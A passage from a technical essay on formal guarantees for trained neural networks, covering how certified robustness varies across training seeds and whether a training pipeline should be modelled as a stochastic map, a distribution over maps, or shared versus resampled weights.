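which means that no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of c by more than ε. The proof does not show that the label of c is right, although a person can check that. It also says nothing about a scene that differs from c by more than ε in even one pixel, such as the same person in a different coat.

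Each of the BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues trained computes a definite function once its weights are frozen. A developer who has only those weights and the network's score on ordinary sentences still cannot tell how far that function relies on word overlap, but running the network on HANS would help.

A defender of the argument can correctly answer that this is ignorance about a function, not a lack of meaning, which is a good reason to separate the two problems. However, the safety proof still lacks the fact it needs. If no verifier can supply that fact and no test data cover the case, the remaining evidence is about how such networks usually turn out. For instance, an engineer might argue that networks from this pipeline nearly always recognise people by shape. That argument is weaker the more seeds lead to a network that does something else. The seed therefore affects how much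 reason there is to trust the function, even though it is not part of the function.

### Claims about a file and claims about a pipeline

Let P be a property such as "certifiably robust on at least 80 of these 100 images". A claim about one artefact, the file of weights w₀, is

P(f(w₀, ·)).

A claim about the pipeline concerns the networks it would return for different seeds:

Pr[P(f(T(s, D), ·))] ≥ 1 − δ,

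where the probability is over the seed s and δ is the acceptable rate of failure. A certificate for w₀ establishes the claim about the file. For the pipeline, it is a single observation.

People often need the broader claim. A researcher who says that a training method produces robust networks is talking about the method, not one trained network. A manufacturer that retrains its camera network every few months wants to know whether the next version will also be safe, and the frozen-weights argument doesn't apply to a network that hasn't been trained yet.

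Le and Cao (2026) measured how much this distinction matters for formal certificates in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits from MNIST, changing only the seed, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Training stopped once accuracy on the test images reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for Mars. They then ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. A network's certified robustness is the percentage of these images for which the verifier found a proof.

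Accuracy varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points for the digits and 0.198 for Mars. Certified robustness varied far more. The last column of the table shows whether networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50.

| Images | ε | Average certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
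| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The contrast with accuracy is a little exaggerated, because stopping at a threshold keeps the accuracies close together. Failing to find a proof within five minutes also does not show that an image is vulnerable, because some seeds may produce networks that are just as robust but harder to verify. Even so, a certificate for one of the digit networks is clearly a poor guide to how many images the verifier could certify for another.

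Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to increase certified robustness. The largest improvements in these papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval. For the digits, the standard deviation across seeds was significantly greater than the largest improvement. For Mars, it was significantly greater than the second-largest improvement, 8.5 points (p = 0.0456), but not significantly greater than the largest, 9.85 points (p = 0.171).

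The Mars result is weak because it uses the highest of six standard deviations, and the other five were at most 6.3. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, and results from methods designed for certified robustness might vary less across seeds. Their recommendation to report this variation still seems right, since without it readers cannot tell whether an improvement comes from the method or the seed.

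### Choosing the best seed

Le and Cao reject the obvious reply that, because a certificate applies to only one network, the developer can train ten networks, verify them all and install the best.

They object that it treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation. This is a sound criticism of the winner's score, because part of the winner's lead is probably luck on the particular images, as in Jordan's accuracy experiments. The developer can correct for this by verifying the winner on fresh images. But the criticism does not affect the certificates, because a proof that no small change to a given image alters the label remains valid however the developer found the network.

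Le and Cao also doubt that a lucky seed will stay lucky on new images. Their own results for the digits suggest that it will, since the correlation between the halves was never below 0.966. For Mars it fell as low as 0.311. Part of the reason may be that each half had only 50 images. If r is the correlation between two halves, a standard formula estimates the share of the variance on all 100 images that reflects lasting differences between networks:

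2r / (1 + r).

This gives at least 98% for the digits, but between 47% and 91% for Mars, depending on ε. On Mars the networks differed less and chance had more influence on the ranking. Verifying more images should make the choice of network more reliable there, although Le and Cao expect more test data to help little with the variation in general. With only ten networks, these estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

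Their remaining objection is that if changing only the seed produces a large gain, we can have little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. This objection does not apply to the certified images and their close neighbours, because a certificate holds regardless of why the network behaves as it does. It is stronger for other inputs, since the certificates cover only small regions around 100 images, and a high score there is not evidence that the network will handle a new camera or an unfamiliar landscape.

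Choosing the best seed is thus a reasonable way to obtain a network with a property that a verifier can check. If 20% of seeds lead to such a network, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 89%, but it falls to 18% if only 2% of seeds do. The procedure is a new pipeline that includes ten training runs and a verifier, and the developer has to repeat it after every update. Under Le and Cao's time limit, verifying 100 images for each of ten networks could take up to 83 hours for one value of ε.

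### Which guarantees survive

Freezing the weights protects some guarantees completely, while others also depend on the hardware or were never available.

| Guarantee | Same file, software and hardware | Same file on a new system | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same input always gives the same output | Yes, if the batch size has no effect | The new system may give different outputs | No |
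| A proof about all inputs in a stated region | Yes, if it covers the arithmetic in use | Only if it also covers the new arithmetic | Needs a new proof |
| An error rate estimated from a held-out test | Yes, for data from the same distribution | Usually close, but worth checking | Needs a new test |
| A property that the architecture enforces, such as equivariance | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, apart from rounding |
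| Correct behaviour where there are neither data nor a proof | No | No | No |

The frozen-weights argument therefore holds for one weight file on one fully specified system. In that case, the function the network computes is the right formal meaning, and the training seed adds nothing to it. An engineer who has to approve a design before training, or promise that next year's version will be safe, does not yet have that file. A formal model for that purpose has to represent the networks that the training pipeline could produce. Such guarantees are possible, but they must cover many possible sets of weights.

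## One stochastic map or a distribution over maps

An engineer who has to approve a design before training can represent the possible networks by a stochastic map or by a distribution over maps. Let X be the set of inputs, Y the set of outputs, P(Y) the set of probability distributions on Y, and Y^X the set of functions from X to Y. In this notation, the two options differ only in the position of an exponent:

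- A stochastic map, or kernel, is an element of P(Y)^X. It is a function that assigns a distribution over outputs to each input.
- A distribution over maps, or random function, is an element of P(Y^X). It is one distribution, and a single draw from it settles the output for every input.

Kaddar and Staton (2023), in *A Model of Stochastic Memoization and Name Generation in Probabilistic Programming*, write a stochastic map as the program type a → Prob b and a distribution over maps as Prob (a → b). They describe the first, a parameterised distribution (kernel), as a key idea in parametric statistics, where a model has a fixed number of parameters. The second, a random function, is a key idea in nonparametric statistics, where the number of parameters can grow with the data.

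A distribution over maps contains far more information than a single stochastic map, or kernel. With n inputs and two possible outputs there are 2ⁿ functions, so a distribution over them takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to specify, while a kernel takes only n. For ten inputs, the distribution takes 1,023 numbers and the kernel takes 10.

Anyone who has a distribution over maps can calculate a kernel from it. If π(f) is the probability of the function f, the kernel is

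q(π)(y|x) = Σ π(f), with the sum over every f for which f(x) = y.

For a training pipeline, π(f) is the probability that training returns a network that computes f, and q(π)(y|x) is the probability that the returned network outputs y on x. Because q(π) gives a separate output distribution for each input, the map q discards any dependence between the outputs on different inputs.

### Four functions on two inputs

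The smallest example of this loss has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, 0 and 1. There are four functions from inputs to outputs, and the table shows three probability distributions over them.

| | Constant mix | Opposite mix | Independent mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(a) = 0 and f(b) = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| f(a) = 0 and f(b) = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
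| Probability that f(a) = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that f(b) = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that f(a) = f(b) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

All three distributions have the same kernel, a fair coin at each input. The kernel alone does not determine how often f(a) and f(b) agree.

Suppose a shows a person in a red coat beside the machine and b shows a person in a blue coat. Under the constant mix, half the training runs return a network that detects both people, and the other half return one that detects neither. Under the opposite mix, every run returns a network that detects exactly one of them. If the machine is safe only when the network detects both, half the runs are acceptable under the constant mix and none are under the opposite mix.

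The distributions also differ in what the engineer can learn about one input by testing the other. Suppose the engineer trains a network, tests it on a and gets 1. The output on b must be 1 under the constant mix and 0 under the opposite mix, but is uncertain under the independent mix. An engineer who knows only the kernel can't infer anything about b from this result. Developers rely on such inferences whenever they test a network on a sample of cases. For example, a BERT network that fails on some HANS sentences probably relies on word overlap, so it will probably fail on similar sentences.

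The problem gets worse with more inputs. Suppose ten scenes each contain a person, and on each scene 90% of seeds lead to a network that detects the person. If the same 10% of networks fail on every scene, 90% of seeds lead to a network that is right on all ten. If failures on different scenes are independent, the figure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If every network fails on exactly one scene, it is zero. The kernel is the same in all three cases, so it can settle a claim about the pipeline that concerns one scene but may not settle one that concerns several.

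The same information determines how much networks vary in accuracy. In Jordan's analysis, the variance of the true error rate across seeds equals the average covariance between errors on two examples. A kernel gives the probability of an error on each example, and therefore the pipeline's average error rate, but it does not give the covariances. The same kernel can therefore describe both a pipeline whose networks are all about equally accurate and one that returns either very good or very bad networks.

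### Marginal and joint predictions

Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction between marginal predictions, which concern one output, and joint predictions, which concern several outputs together. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network predicts which label a random person would choose and gives each a probability of 0.5. People may be evenly divided, or the network may have had too little training data to show which label they choose.

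The two situations lead to different predictions about a pair of people. If people are evenly divided, each of the four possible pairs of labels has probability 0.25, and one person's label gives no information about the other's. If the data are insufficient, the prediction should be "both rabbit" or "both duck", each with probability 0.5, so one label determines the other. The first case is like flipping a fair coin twice, and the second is like twice flipping a coin that has either two heads or two tails.

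Let k(y|x) be the probability that a conventional network gives to output y on input x. The usual joint prediction for n inputs multiplies these probabilities:

k(y₁|x₁) · k(y₂|x₂) · … · k(yₙ|xₙ).

This treats the outputs as independent. An epistemic neural network has an additional input z, called the epistemic index, which takes one random value for all n inputs. If z has probability p(z), the joint prediction is

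Σ p(z) · k_z(y₁|x₁) · k_z(y₂|x₂) · … · k_z(yₙ|xₙ), with the sum over z.

For a continuous z, an integral replaces the sum. The index has the same mathematical role as the seed in training, because each value of z selects a complete map. If that map is itself random, the whole object is a distribution over stochastic maps, an element of P(P(Y)^X). This type suits a pipeline that produces language models, because each trained model also samples its output.

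Osband and colleagues treat two such systems as equivalent if they give the same joint predictions for every finite list of inputs. This is a useful criterion for a formal meaning because it doesn't depend on weights, so two pipelines with different architectures could satisfy it.

The usual measure of a network's predictions is the log loss, −ln k(y|x), where y is the correct output. It scores one output at a time, so it cannot detect a bad joint prediction. In the rabbit example, suppose everyone chooses the same label but the data do not show which. For a single label, the product formula and the correct joint prediction both have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. For a pair of labels, the product formula has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, while the correct joint prediction still has a loss of 0.69.

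The difference can affect decisions. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the two labels match, and declining it pays 0.75. The product formula gives a 0.5 probability of a match, so someone using it would decline a bet that is certain to win. More generally, Osband and colleagues prove that in at least one decision problem, a network with a small expected marginal loss leads to actions no better than random guesses, while a small expected joint loss leads to nearly optimal actions in every decision problem of the kind they consider.

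They also found that adding a small component that depends on z to a ResNet trained on ImageNet hardly changed the marginal loss but reduced the joint loss below that of an ensemble of 100 networks. Such a difference can be hard to measure when inputs have many dimensions. A test may then need a very large number of randomly chosen inputs to reveal anything that the marginal loss does not, presumably because few of those inputs are closely related. The researchers therefore used a special method to choose test inputs.

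### Function spaces for continuous inputs

If X and Y are finite, any list of non-negative numbers, one for each map, that sum to 1 defines a distribution over maps. Continuous inputs, such as pixel brightness measured as a real number, require more care because standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. The family of measurable sets contains the intervals and is closed under complements and countable unions. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs it maps into that set also form a measurable set.

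A distribution over functions needs a family of measurable sets of functions. It should also be possible to draw a function f, choose an input x and ask how f(x) is distributed, which requires the evaluation map

(f, x) ↦ f(x)

to be measurable. Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, start from a theorem of Aumann that rules this out. If f can be any measurable function from real numbers to real numbers, no choice of measurable sets of functions makes evaluation measurable.

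The obstacle is the complexity of measurable sets. One can build them from intervals in rounds of complements and countable unions, but no fixed countable number of rounds produces them all. If evaluation were measurable, a single countable number of rounds would be enough for every measurable function.

Heunen and colleagues get around this by starting from random variables instead of measurable sets. Their quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X, which serve as the permitted random elements of X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

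- It contains every constant function.
- If it contains α, and g is a measurable function from real numbers to real numbers, it contains the function r ↦ α(g(r)).
- If someone divides the real line into countably many measurable pieces and uses a permitted function on each piece, the combined function is also permitted.

A map between two such spaces is acceptable if it turns permitted random elements into permitted random elements. The acceptable maps from X to Y themselves form a quasi-Borel space, Y^X. A function α from the real numbers to Y^X is a permitted random element of Y^X if (r, x) ↦ α(r)(x) is an acceptable map from ℝ × X to Y. This definition ensures that evaluation, which sends (f, x) to f(x), is always acceptable.

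A probability distribution on a quasi-Borel space is a pair (α, μ), where μ is an ordinary distribution on the real numbers and α turns each real number into an element of the space. Two pairs count as the same distribution if they give the same probability to every measurable set. This definition suits a training pipeline well, with the seed s as the source of randomness, μ as its distribution, and α(s) as the map f(T(s, D), ·) that training returns.

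Heunen and colleagues give the example of a program that fits a straight line to five points. Before using the data, it draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. It then returns the function x ↦ slope · x + intercept, so its meaning is a distribution over functions. The corresponding kernel gives only the distribution of f(x) for each x, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3√(x² + 1). Every function the program can return is a line and so satisfies f(2) = 2f(1) − f(0), but this equation cannot be derived from the kernel.

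For a network with a fixed architecture, one can avoid function spaces by putting the distribution on the weights. The map f(w, x) is an ordinary measurable function of two lists of numbers, so Aumann's theorem presents no difficulty. Heunen and colleagues acknowledge that the line-fitting program could similarly use a distribution over slopes and intercepts. With a function space, however, the rest of a program need not refer to the parameters. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (Dash, Kaddar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this advantage with one regression program that accepts any initial distribution over functions, including straight lines, piecewise linear functions and Gaussian processes. Similarly, a proof about a system could remain valid when the developer changes the network's architecture, provided the distribution over maps stays the same.

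### From a kernel back to a random function

Although q discards information, every kernel with real-valued outputs comes from some random function. This follows from the randomisation lemma, a standard result that Heunen and colleagues use. Let k be a kernel from X to the real numbers, and let r be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then there is a measurable function g(r, x) such that, for each x, g(r, x) has the distribution that k assigns to x.

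The usual construction sets g(r, x) to the smallest y for which k assigns probability at least r to outputs no greater than y. In the two-input example, k is a fair coin at both inputs, so the construction gives 0 at both if r is at most 1/2 and 1 at both otherwise. This is the constant mix. But 1 − r is also uniform, so one could use r at a and 1 − r at b. This also satisfies the lemma, but gives the opposite mix (except when r = 1/2, which has probability zero).

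Heunen and colleagues restate the lemma for function spaces. Their Theorem 26 establishes that, for any quasi-Borel space X, the space of kernels P(ℝ)^X is a quotient of the space of random functions P(ℝ^X), where ℝ is the set of real numbers. The proof has two parts:

1. Given a kernel, the randomisation lemma supplies a function g(r, x). Fixing r gives a function of x alone, so a random r gives a random function, and q turns this into the original kernel. Every kernel therefore comes from at least one random function.
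2. Now suppose that the kernel also depends on a real number t. Applying the lemma to t and x together gives random functions that depend on t in a permitted way. The structure of the space of kernels therefore comes entirely from the space of random functions.

The random function in the theorem need not be unique, as the two-input example shows. If an engineer has recorded only how often retrained networks give each output on each input, the lemma would give a random function that matches the record but may not describe the pipeline. For the ten scenes with a person, the usual construction makes the same 10% of networks fail on all ten, so the engineer would expect 90% of networks to be right on every scene. That is the highest figure compatible with the record.

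Another way back is to assume that outputs on different inputs are independent. Kaddar and Staton study a programming operation that does this, called stochastic memoisation. It makes one random choice for each input and stores the result, a feature that becomes important when a system uses a component repeatedly. Its type is

(a → Prob b) → Prob (a → b),

so it turns a kernel into a random function. If X is finite, the probability of a function f is the product of k(f(x)|x) over all x. If X is countably infinite, Kolmogorov's extension theorem supplies a distribution with the same independence.

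Memoising a kernel and then applying q returns the kernel, but applying q to a random function and then memoising does not generally return the original random function. In the two-input example, applying q to the constant mix and then memoising gives the independent mix. Memoisation therefore adds an independence assumption that is often false for a trained network.

### Independent noise on a continuum

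If the inputs form a continuum, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, this method fails even as a mathematical construction. Memoising a fair coin would require an independent toss for every real number. Kaddar and Staton call the result white noise and explain why neither standard framework can accommodate it. Ordinary measure theory has a white-noise distribution, but the evaluation map is not measurable, so we cannot draw a function and apply it to a random input. Quasi-Borel spaces allow evaluation but have no white-noise distribution.

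To see why, suppose there were such a random function. In a quasi-Borel space it would have the form g(r, x), measurable in r and x together, with values 0 and 1. Let h = g − 1/2, so that h is always 1/2 or −1/2. For any interval A, the average over r of the square of ∫ h(r, x) dx is

∫∫ E[h(r, x) · h(r, x′)] dx dx′,

where E denotes the average over r, and x and x′ both range over A. If x and x′ are different, h(r, x) and h(r, x′) are independent with mean zero, so the average of their product is zero. The pairs with x = x′ form a diagonal line, which has no area and contributes nothing. The whole expression is therefore zero, which means that ∫ h(r, x) dx is zero with probability 1. This applies to every interval with rational endpoints at once, since there are only countably many. A function whose integral is zero over all of these intervals must itself be zero almost everywhere, but h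 is never zero.

This is consistent with Theorem 26, because the kernel that assigns a fair coin to every real number comes from a random function, such as one that tosses a single coin and uses the result for every input. It cannot come from a random function whose outputs are all independent.

Kaddar and Staton construct a different model in which a restricted form of white noise is possible. They replace real numbers with abstract names that never coincide by chance, and represent the stored coin tosses as finite tables that can grow. In this model, programs can apply the random functions, and reordering independent steps does not change the result. The model covers memoised coin tosses, but not arbitrary functions or kernels.

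White noise would be a poor model of a trained network in any case. Memoisation is always possible in principle for digital images, because they have finitely many possible values. But memoisation would give two images independent outputs even if they differed by one brightness level in a single pixel. Real networks usually treat such images alike, and local robustness verifiers prove this for whole regions of images. Independence is therefore not a neutral default when only the kernel is available.

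### Separate weights and shared weights

Category theory offers two ways to combine components while keeping their weights explicit. They differ in what happens to the weights.

Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, use the Para construction. In this setting, a map from A to B consists of a parameter space W and a map

f: W ⊗ A → B,

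where ⊗ combines two inputs into a pair. If a second component maps B to C and has parameter space W′, the combined map has parameter space W′ ⊗ W. Each component therefore keeps its own weights. This is the natural arrangement for building a network out of layers, since training adjusts each layer separately.

The parametric Markov category has a different rule for combining maps. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for comparing how informative different experiments are, not for neural networks. The construction starts with a Markov category C and a fixed parameter space W. In the new category, C_W, a map from A to X is a map W ⊗ A → X in C. When two maps are combined, the copy operation sends the same value of W to both.

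Consider two copies of a network side by side, with inputs a and b. Let ρ(w) be the probability of the weights w, and f(y|w, x) the probability of output y on input x when the weights are w. If each copy has its own independently drawn weights, as Para permits, the probability of the outputs y and y′ is

[Σ ρ(w) · f(y|w, a)] · [Σ ρ(w′) · f(y′|w′, b)], with the sums over w and w′.

If both copies have the same weights, as in C_W, it is

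Σ ρ(w) · f(y|w, a) · f(y′|w, b), with the sum over w.

These have the same form as the two joint predictions in Osband and colleagues' work. For the constant mix, separate weights give each of the four output pairs a probability of 1/4, while shared weights give only (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/2.

Either framework can represent both situations. In Para, one can replace a parameter space with another using a map between them, which Cruttwell and colleagues call reparametrisation. Reparametrising with the copy map W → W ⊗ W gives both components the same weights. In C_W, one can choose W to be a pair of parameter spaces and let each component ignore one of them. A sensible modelling rule is to include one parameter space for each training run, however many devices use the resulting network.

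C_W also shows how a trained network can be deterministic even though training is random. In C_W, both runs in the copying test for determinism use the same weights w, so a network without sampling noise gives the same output for the same input and passes the test. The kernel obtained by averaging over w usually fails it.

C_W uses the space of weights instead of an object that represents all functions from X to Y, so it can represent a training pipeline with ordinary probability theory. Fritz and colleagues show that many Markov categories contain an object PY of distributions on Y, such that each kernel from X to Y corresponds to exactly one deterministic map from X to PY. This is the categorical form of P(Y)^X. The corresponding form of P(Y^X) would also need the function object Y^X, and Aumann's theorem is an obstacle to this when inputs are continuous.

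### How existing work models learned networks

Formal accounts of learned networks differ in where they locate the randomness. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, represents one step of text generation as a composition of three kernels:

k = k_head ∘ k_backbone ∘ k_embedding.

The embedding turns the text so far into lists of numbers, and the backbone, which contains most of the network, turns these into a single list. Both steps are deterministic. The head assigns a probability to each possible next token, and randomness enters only when the software samples from these probabilities. The weights are fixed throughout. Zhang's kernel is therefore a suitable meaning for one frozen language model, but it does not describe the different models that a training pipeline could return.

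This can cause confusion, because averaging over many trained models also gives a kernel from texts to tokens. That kernel can equal the kernel of a single noisy model, although it describes a training pipeline that produces different models.

Zhang's account of training is compatible with underspecification. Zhang treats the usual training objective as minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the kernel that generated the data and the model's kernel. The average reaches zero exactly when the two kernels agree on almost every text that the data distribution can produce. Texts with probability zero do not affect the average, so two models could both reach the minimum and still differ on prompts that never occur in the data, as in the experiment by Reizinger and colleagues.

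Kamiya and Welliaveetil (2021), in *A category theory framework for Bayesian learning*, include uncertainty about the weights. They begin with a prior distribution on a parameter space M and a model that maps M and an input to an output. Bayesian inversion, the categorical form of Bayes' rule, turns this model around to obtain a posterior distribution on M from the data. To predict the output y on a new input x, they average over the posterior:

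p(y|x, data) = ∫ p(y|x, m) · p(m|data) dm.

The result is a kernel, so this last step has the same effect as q. The learning that comes before it, however, depends on shared parameters. To update on n data points at once, Kamiya and Welliaveetil copy a single value of M n times and use one copy for each data point. For two data points z₁ and z₂, the posterior probability of m is proportional to

p(z₁|m) · p(z₂|m) · p(m).

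If each data point had its own independent value of M, observing one point would reveal nothing about the others, and the system could not learn. In a finite example, they check that updating on all the data at once gives the same posterior as updating on one point at a time. They do not establish which conditions guarantee this in general.

Their framework therefore contains everything needed for a distribution over maps. That distribution is lost only if someone keeps the predictive kernel and discards the posterior. How well the posterior describes what a real training pipeline returns depends on how the developer obtains the posterior.

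### When the kernel is enough

The kernel is simpler to store, estimate and combine with other components, and for many purposes it gives the right answer. The clearest case is a system that uses the network once, on an input chosen without knowledge of the weights. Let h(z|y) be the probability that the rest of the system does z when the network outputs y, and suppose that h does not depend on the weights. Averaging over the weights gives

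Σ ρ(w) · Σ h(z|y) · f(y|w, x) = Σ h(z|y) · [Σ ρ(w) · f(y|w, x)],

where the sums are over w and y. The expression in square brackets is the kernel, so it makes no difference whether one averages before or after adding the rest of the system. For instance, if 90% of seeds lead to a network that outputs 1 when a person is present, the relay described earlier stops the machine with probability 0.857, just as it did with the single noisy network.

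The condition on the choice of input matters for security because an attacker who can examine the trained network may choose an input on which it fails. In the two-input example, suppose that an output of 0 is a failure. The kernel gives a failure probability of 1/2 at both a and b. Under the constant mix, half of the networks never fail, so an attacker succeeds against only the other half. Under the opposite mix, every network fails on one input, so the attacker always succeeds.

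A kernel is also enough to calculate averages, such as the average error rate of a pipeline. If a network misses the person in each of ten scenes with probability 0.1, the expected number of misses is 1, whether or not the misses tend to occur together. But the probability of at least one miss depends on how often they occur together, which the kernel doesn't specify, so it could be anything from 10% to 100%.

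With finitely many inputs, the kernel determines the whole distribution over maps when all seeds give the same output on every input except at most one. Then q discards no dependence between outputs on different inputs. A developer could get closer to this case by constraining the pipeline, but retraining a few times would not prove that all seeds agree.

The kernel can support a cautious guarantee even when it does not determine the distribution over maps. The probability that a network fails on at least one of several inputs is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If each of ten scenes has a failure probability of 0.1%, at least 99% of training runs will return a network that handles all ten, however the failures are related. The bound weakens as scenes are added, and at 1,000 scenes the sum reaches 100%, so the bound is useless. A stronger guarantee would need information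 about how often the same networks fail on different scenes. A developer who has retrained the network many times can estimate this by keeping the networks or each run's outputs, rather than only the frequency of each output on each scene.

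## Using the same component more than once

A kernel is enough to model a system that uses a network once, but many systems use the same network repeatedly. A factory may install the same weight file in two cameras so that one can cover for the other. A robot's planner may look many steps ahead by feeding each of a network's predictions back in as the next input. A formal model of such a system must specify whether all uses share one draw of the weights (held-fixed weights) or each use gets a fresh draw (resampled weights).

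### Two copies of one network

Suppose the machine has two cameras that record the same image, each with its own copy of the network, and it stops if either copy outputs 1. In one scene with a person, 10% of seeds produce a network that misses the person. If both copies come from one weight file and have no sampling noise, they always give the same answer, so the probability that both miss the person is 10%, the same as for a single network. An engineer who modelled the copies as two independent uses of the kernel would multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and get 1%.

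Adding more copies doesn't help. With three copies and a majority vote, the same mistaken calculation gives an error rate of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, but the correct rate is still 10%.

Two networks trained with independent seeds would both miss the person in this scene only 1% of the time. The benefit is usually smaller if the 10% is an average over many scenes. Let q(x) be the share of seeds that fail on scene x. Both networks fail on x with probability q(x)², and the average of q(x)² over all scenes is more than 1% unless q(x) is the same for every scene. In the extreme case, every seed fails on the same tenth of the scenes, and a second network doesn't reduce the failure rate at all.

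The 100 BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned were close to this extreme on ordinary test data. Each was wrong on at least 15.2% of the sentence pairs, but any two disagreed on an average of only 6.9%. Two networks always disagree when exactly one is wrong, so on average both must have been wrong on at least (2 × 15.2 − 6.9)/2, or nearly 12%, of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 3%. A second BERT trained with a new seed would therefore have been a weak safeguard on these data, though better than an exact copy of the first.

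### The two composites in a loop

Now suppose that a network predicts the next state of a system from its current state, and a simulation applies it n times. As before, ρ(w) is the probability of the weights w, and f(x′|w, x) is now the probability that a network with those weights moves the state from x to x′. With held-fixed weights, the probability of the trajectory x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from a starting state x₀ is

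Σ ρ(w) · f(x₁|w, x₀) · f(x₂|w, x₁) · … · f(xₙ|w, xₙ₋₁), with one sum over w.

With resampled weights, it is

Applying the component n times, with a separate sum over w in each bracket, gives [Σ ρ(w) · f(x₁|w, x₀)] · [Σ ρ(w) · f(x₂|w, x₁)] · … · [Σ ρ(w) · f(xₙ|w, xₙ₋₁)].

The held-fixed formula averages once, over whole trajectories, while the resampled formula averages inside every step. Each bracket in the resampled formula is the kernel, so composing the kernel with itself resamples the weights at each step.

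The formulas agree for a single step. They also agree for any number of steps if all the probability is on weights that compute the same map, because averaging then changes nothing. If one map has probability 1 − δ instead of 1, the results can differ, but only by a limited amount. A single draw returns that map with probability 1 − δ, and n separate draws all return it with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. The two formulas can therefore disagree about the probability of any event by at most

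1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

For δ = 0.1% and 25 steps, this is about 2.5 percentage points. If the pipeline is underspecified, there may be no single map with a probability close to 1, and then the bound is of little use.

The formulas also differ in whether the trajectory is a Markov process, one in which the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next. The trajectory is Markov when the weights are resampled but generally not when they are held fixed, because earlier moves are then evidence about which network is in use. With fixed weights, the pair (x, w) is still a Markov process, in which each step updates x and copies w unchanged. A model can therefore represent a fixed network correctly by including the weights in the state, but this makes the state much larger.

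### A drift that looks safe

Suppose the state is a position x on a line, which starts at 0 and changes by θ at each step. Given the data, two maps are equally plausible, one with θ = +1 and the other with θ = −1. The system is safe while |x| is at most 15, and an engineer wants to know whether it will stay safe for 25 steps.

If θ is held fixed, the position after n steps is either n or −n. Every trajectory leaves the safe region at step 16, so the probability of staying safe is zero.

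If the simulation resamples θ at each step, the position follows a random walk in which steps to the left and right mostly cancel. Each walk that reaches 16 and then ends below it has a mirror image, from the moment it reaches 16, that ends above it. A walk cannot end exactly at 16 after an odd number of steps. The chance of reaching 16 within 25 steps is therefore twice the chance of ending at 17 or more, which requires at least 21 steps to the right:

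2 × 15,276 / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.091%.

Reaching −16 is equally likely, and 25 steps are too few to reach both limits, so about 0.18% of walks leave the safe region. The calculation therefore gives the system a 99.8% probability of staying safe, even though it is certain to fail.

Testing single steps would not reveal the problem, since both models give +1 and −1 equal probability. The average position is also zero at every step in both. But the standard deviation after n steps is n when θ is held fixed and √n when θ is resampled, so after 25 steps it is 25 in the first case and 5 in the second.

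### When resampling is too pessimistic

Resampling can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose two models of a system are equally plausible. Under one it never fails, and under the other it has a 20% chance of failing at each step. The chance of surviving ten steps is then

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 55%

if the model is held fixed. If the calculation resamples the model, each step has an average survival chance of 90%, and the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The gap widens with time. After 50 steps the held-fixed figure is still 50%, while the resampled one is 0.5%.

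When the model is held fixed, survival is also evidence that it is reliable. After a system has survived ten steps, the probability that it is the reliable kind is 0.5/0.554, or 90%, so its chance of surviving the next step has risen from 90% to 98%. Under resampling, the chance of surviving the next step stays at 90%, however long the system has run.

The survival and redundancy examples follow from the same inequality. Let p(w) be the probability of some event at one use of a network with weights w, and suppose that for given weights this probability is the same and independent at every use. Then

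average of p(w)ⁿ ≥ (average of p(w))ⁿ.

The left side is the held-fixed probability that the event happens at all n uses, and the right side is the resampled probability. Resampling therefore underestimates both the chance that every use succeeds and the chance that every use fails. It understates the reliability of a system that needs every step to succeed, and overstates the reliability of one that fails only when all its backups fail. The inequality does not apply to the drift, where no single step is a failure and the harm comes from small moves adding up in one direction. An engineer needs to know how the system fails before treating the resampled figure as a cautious estimate.

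### Dividing time into smaller steps

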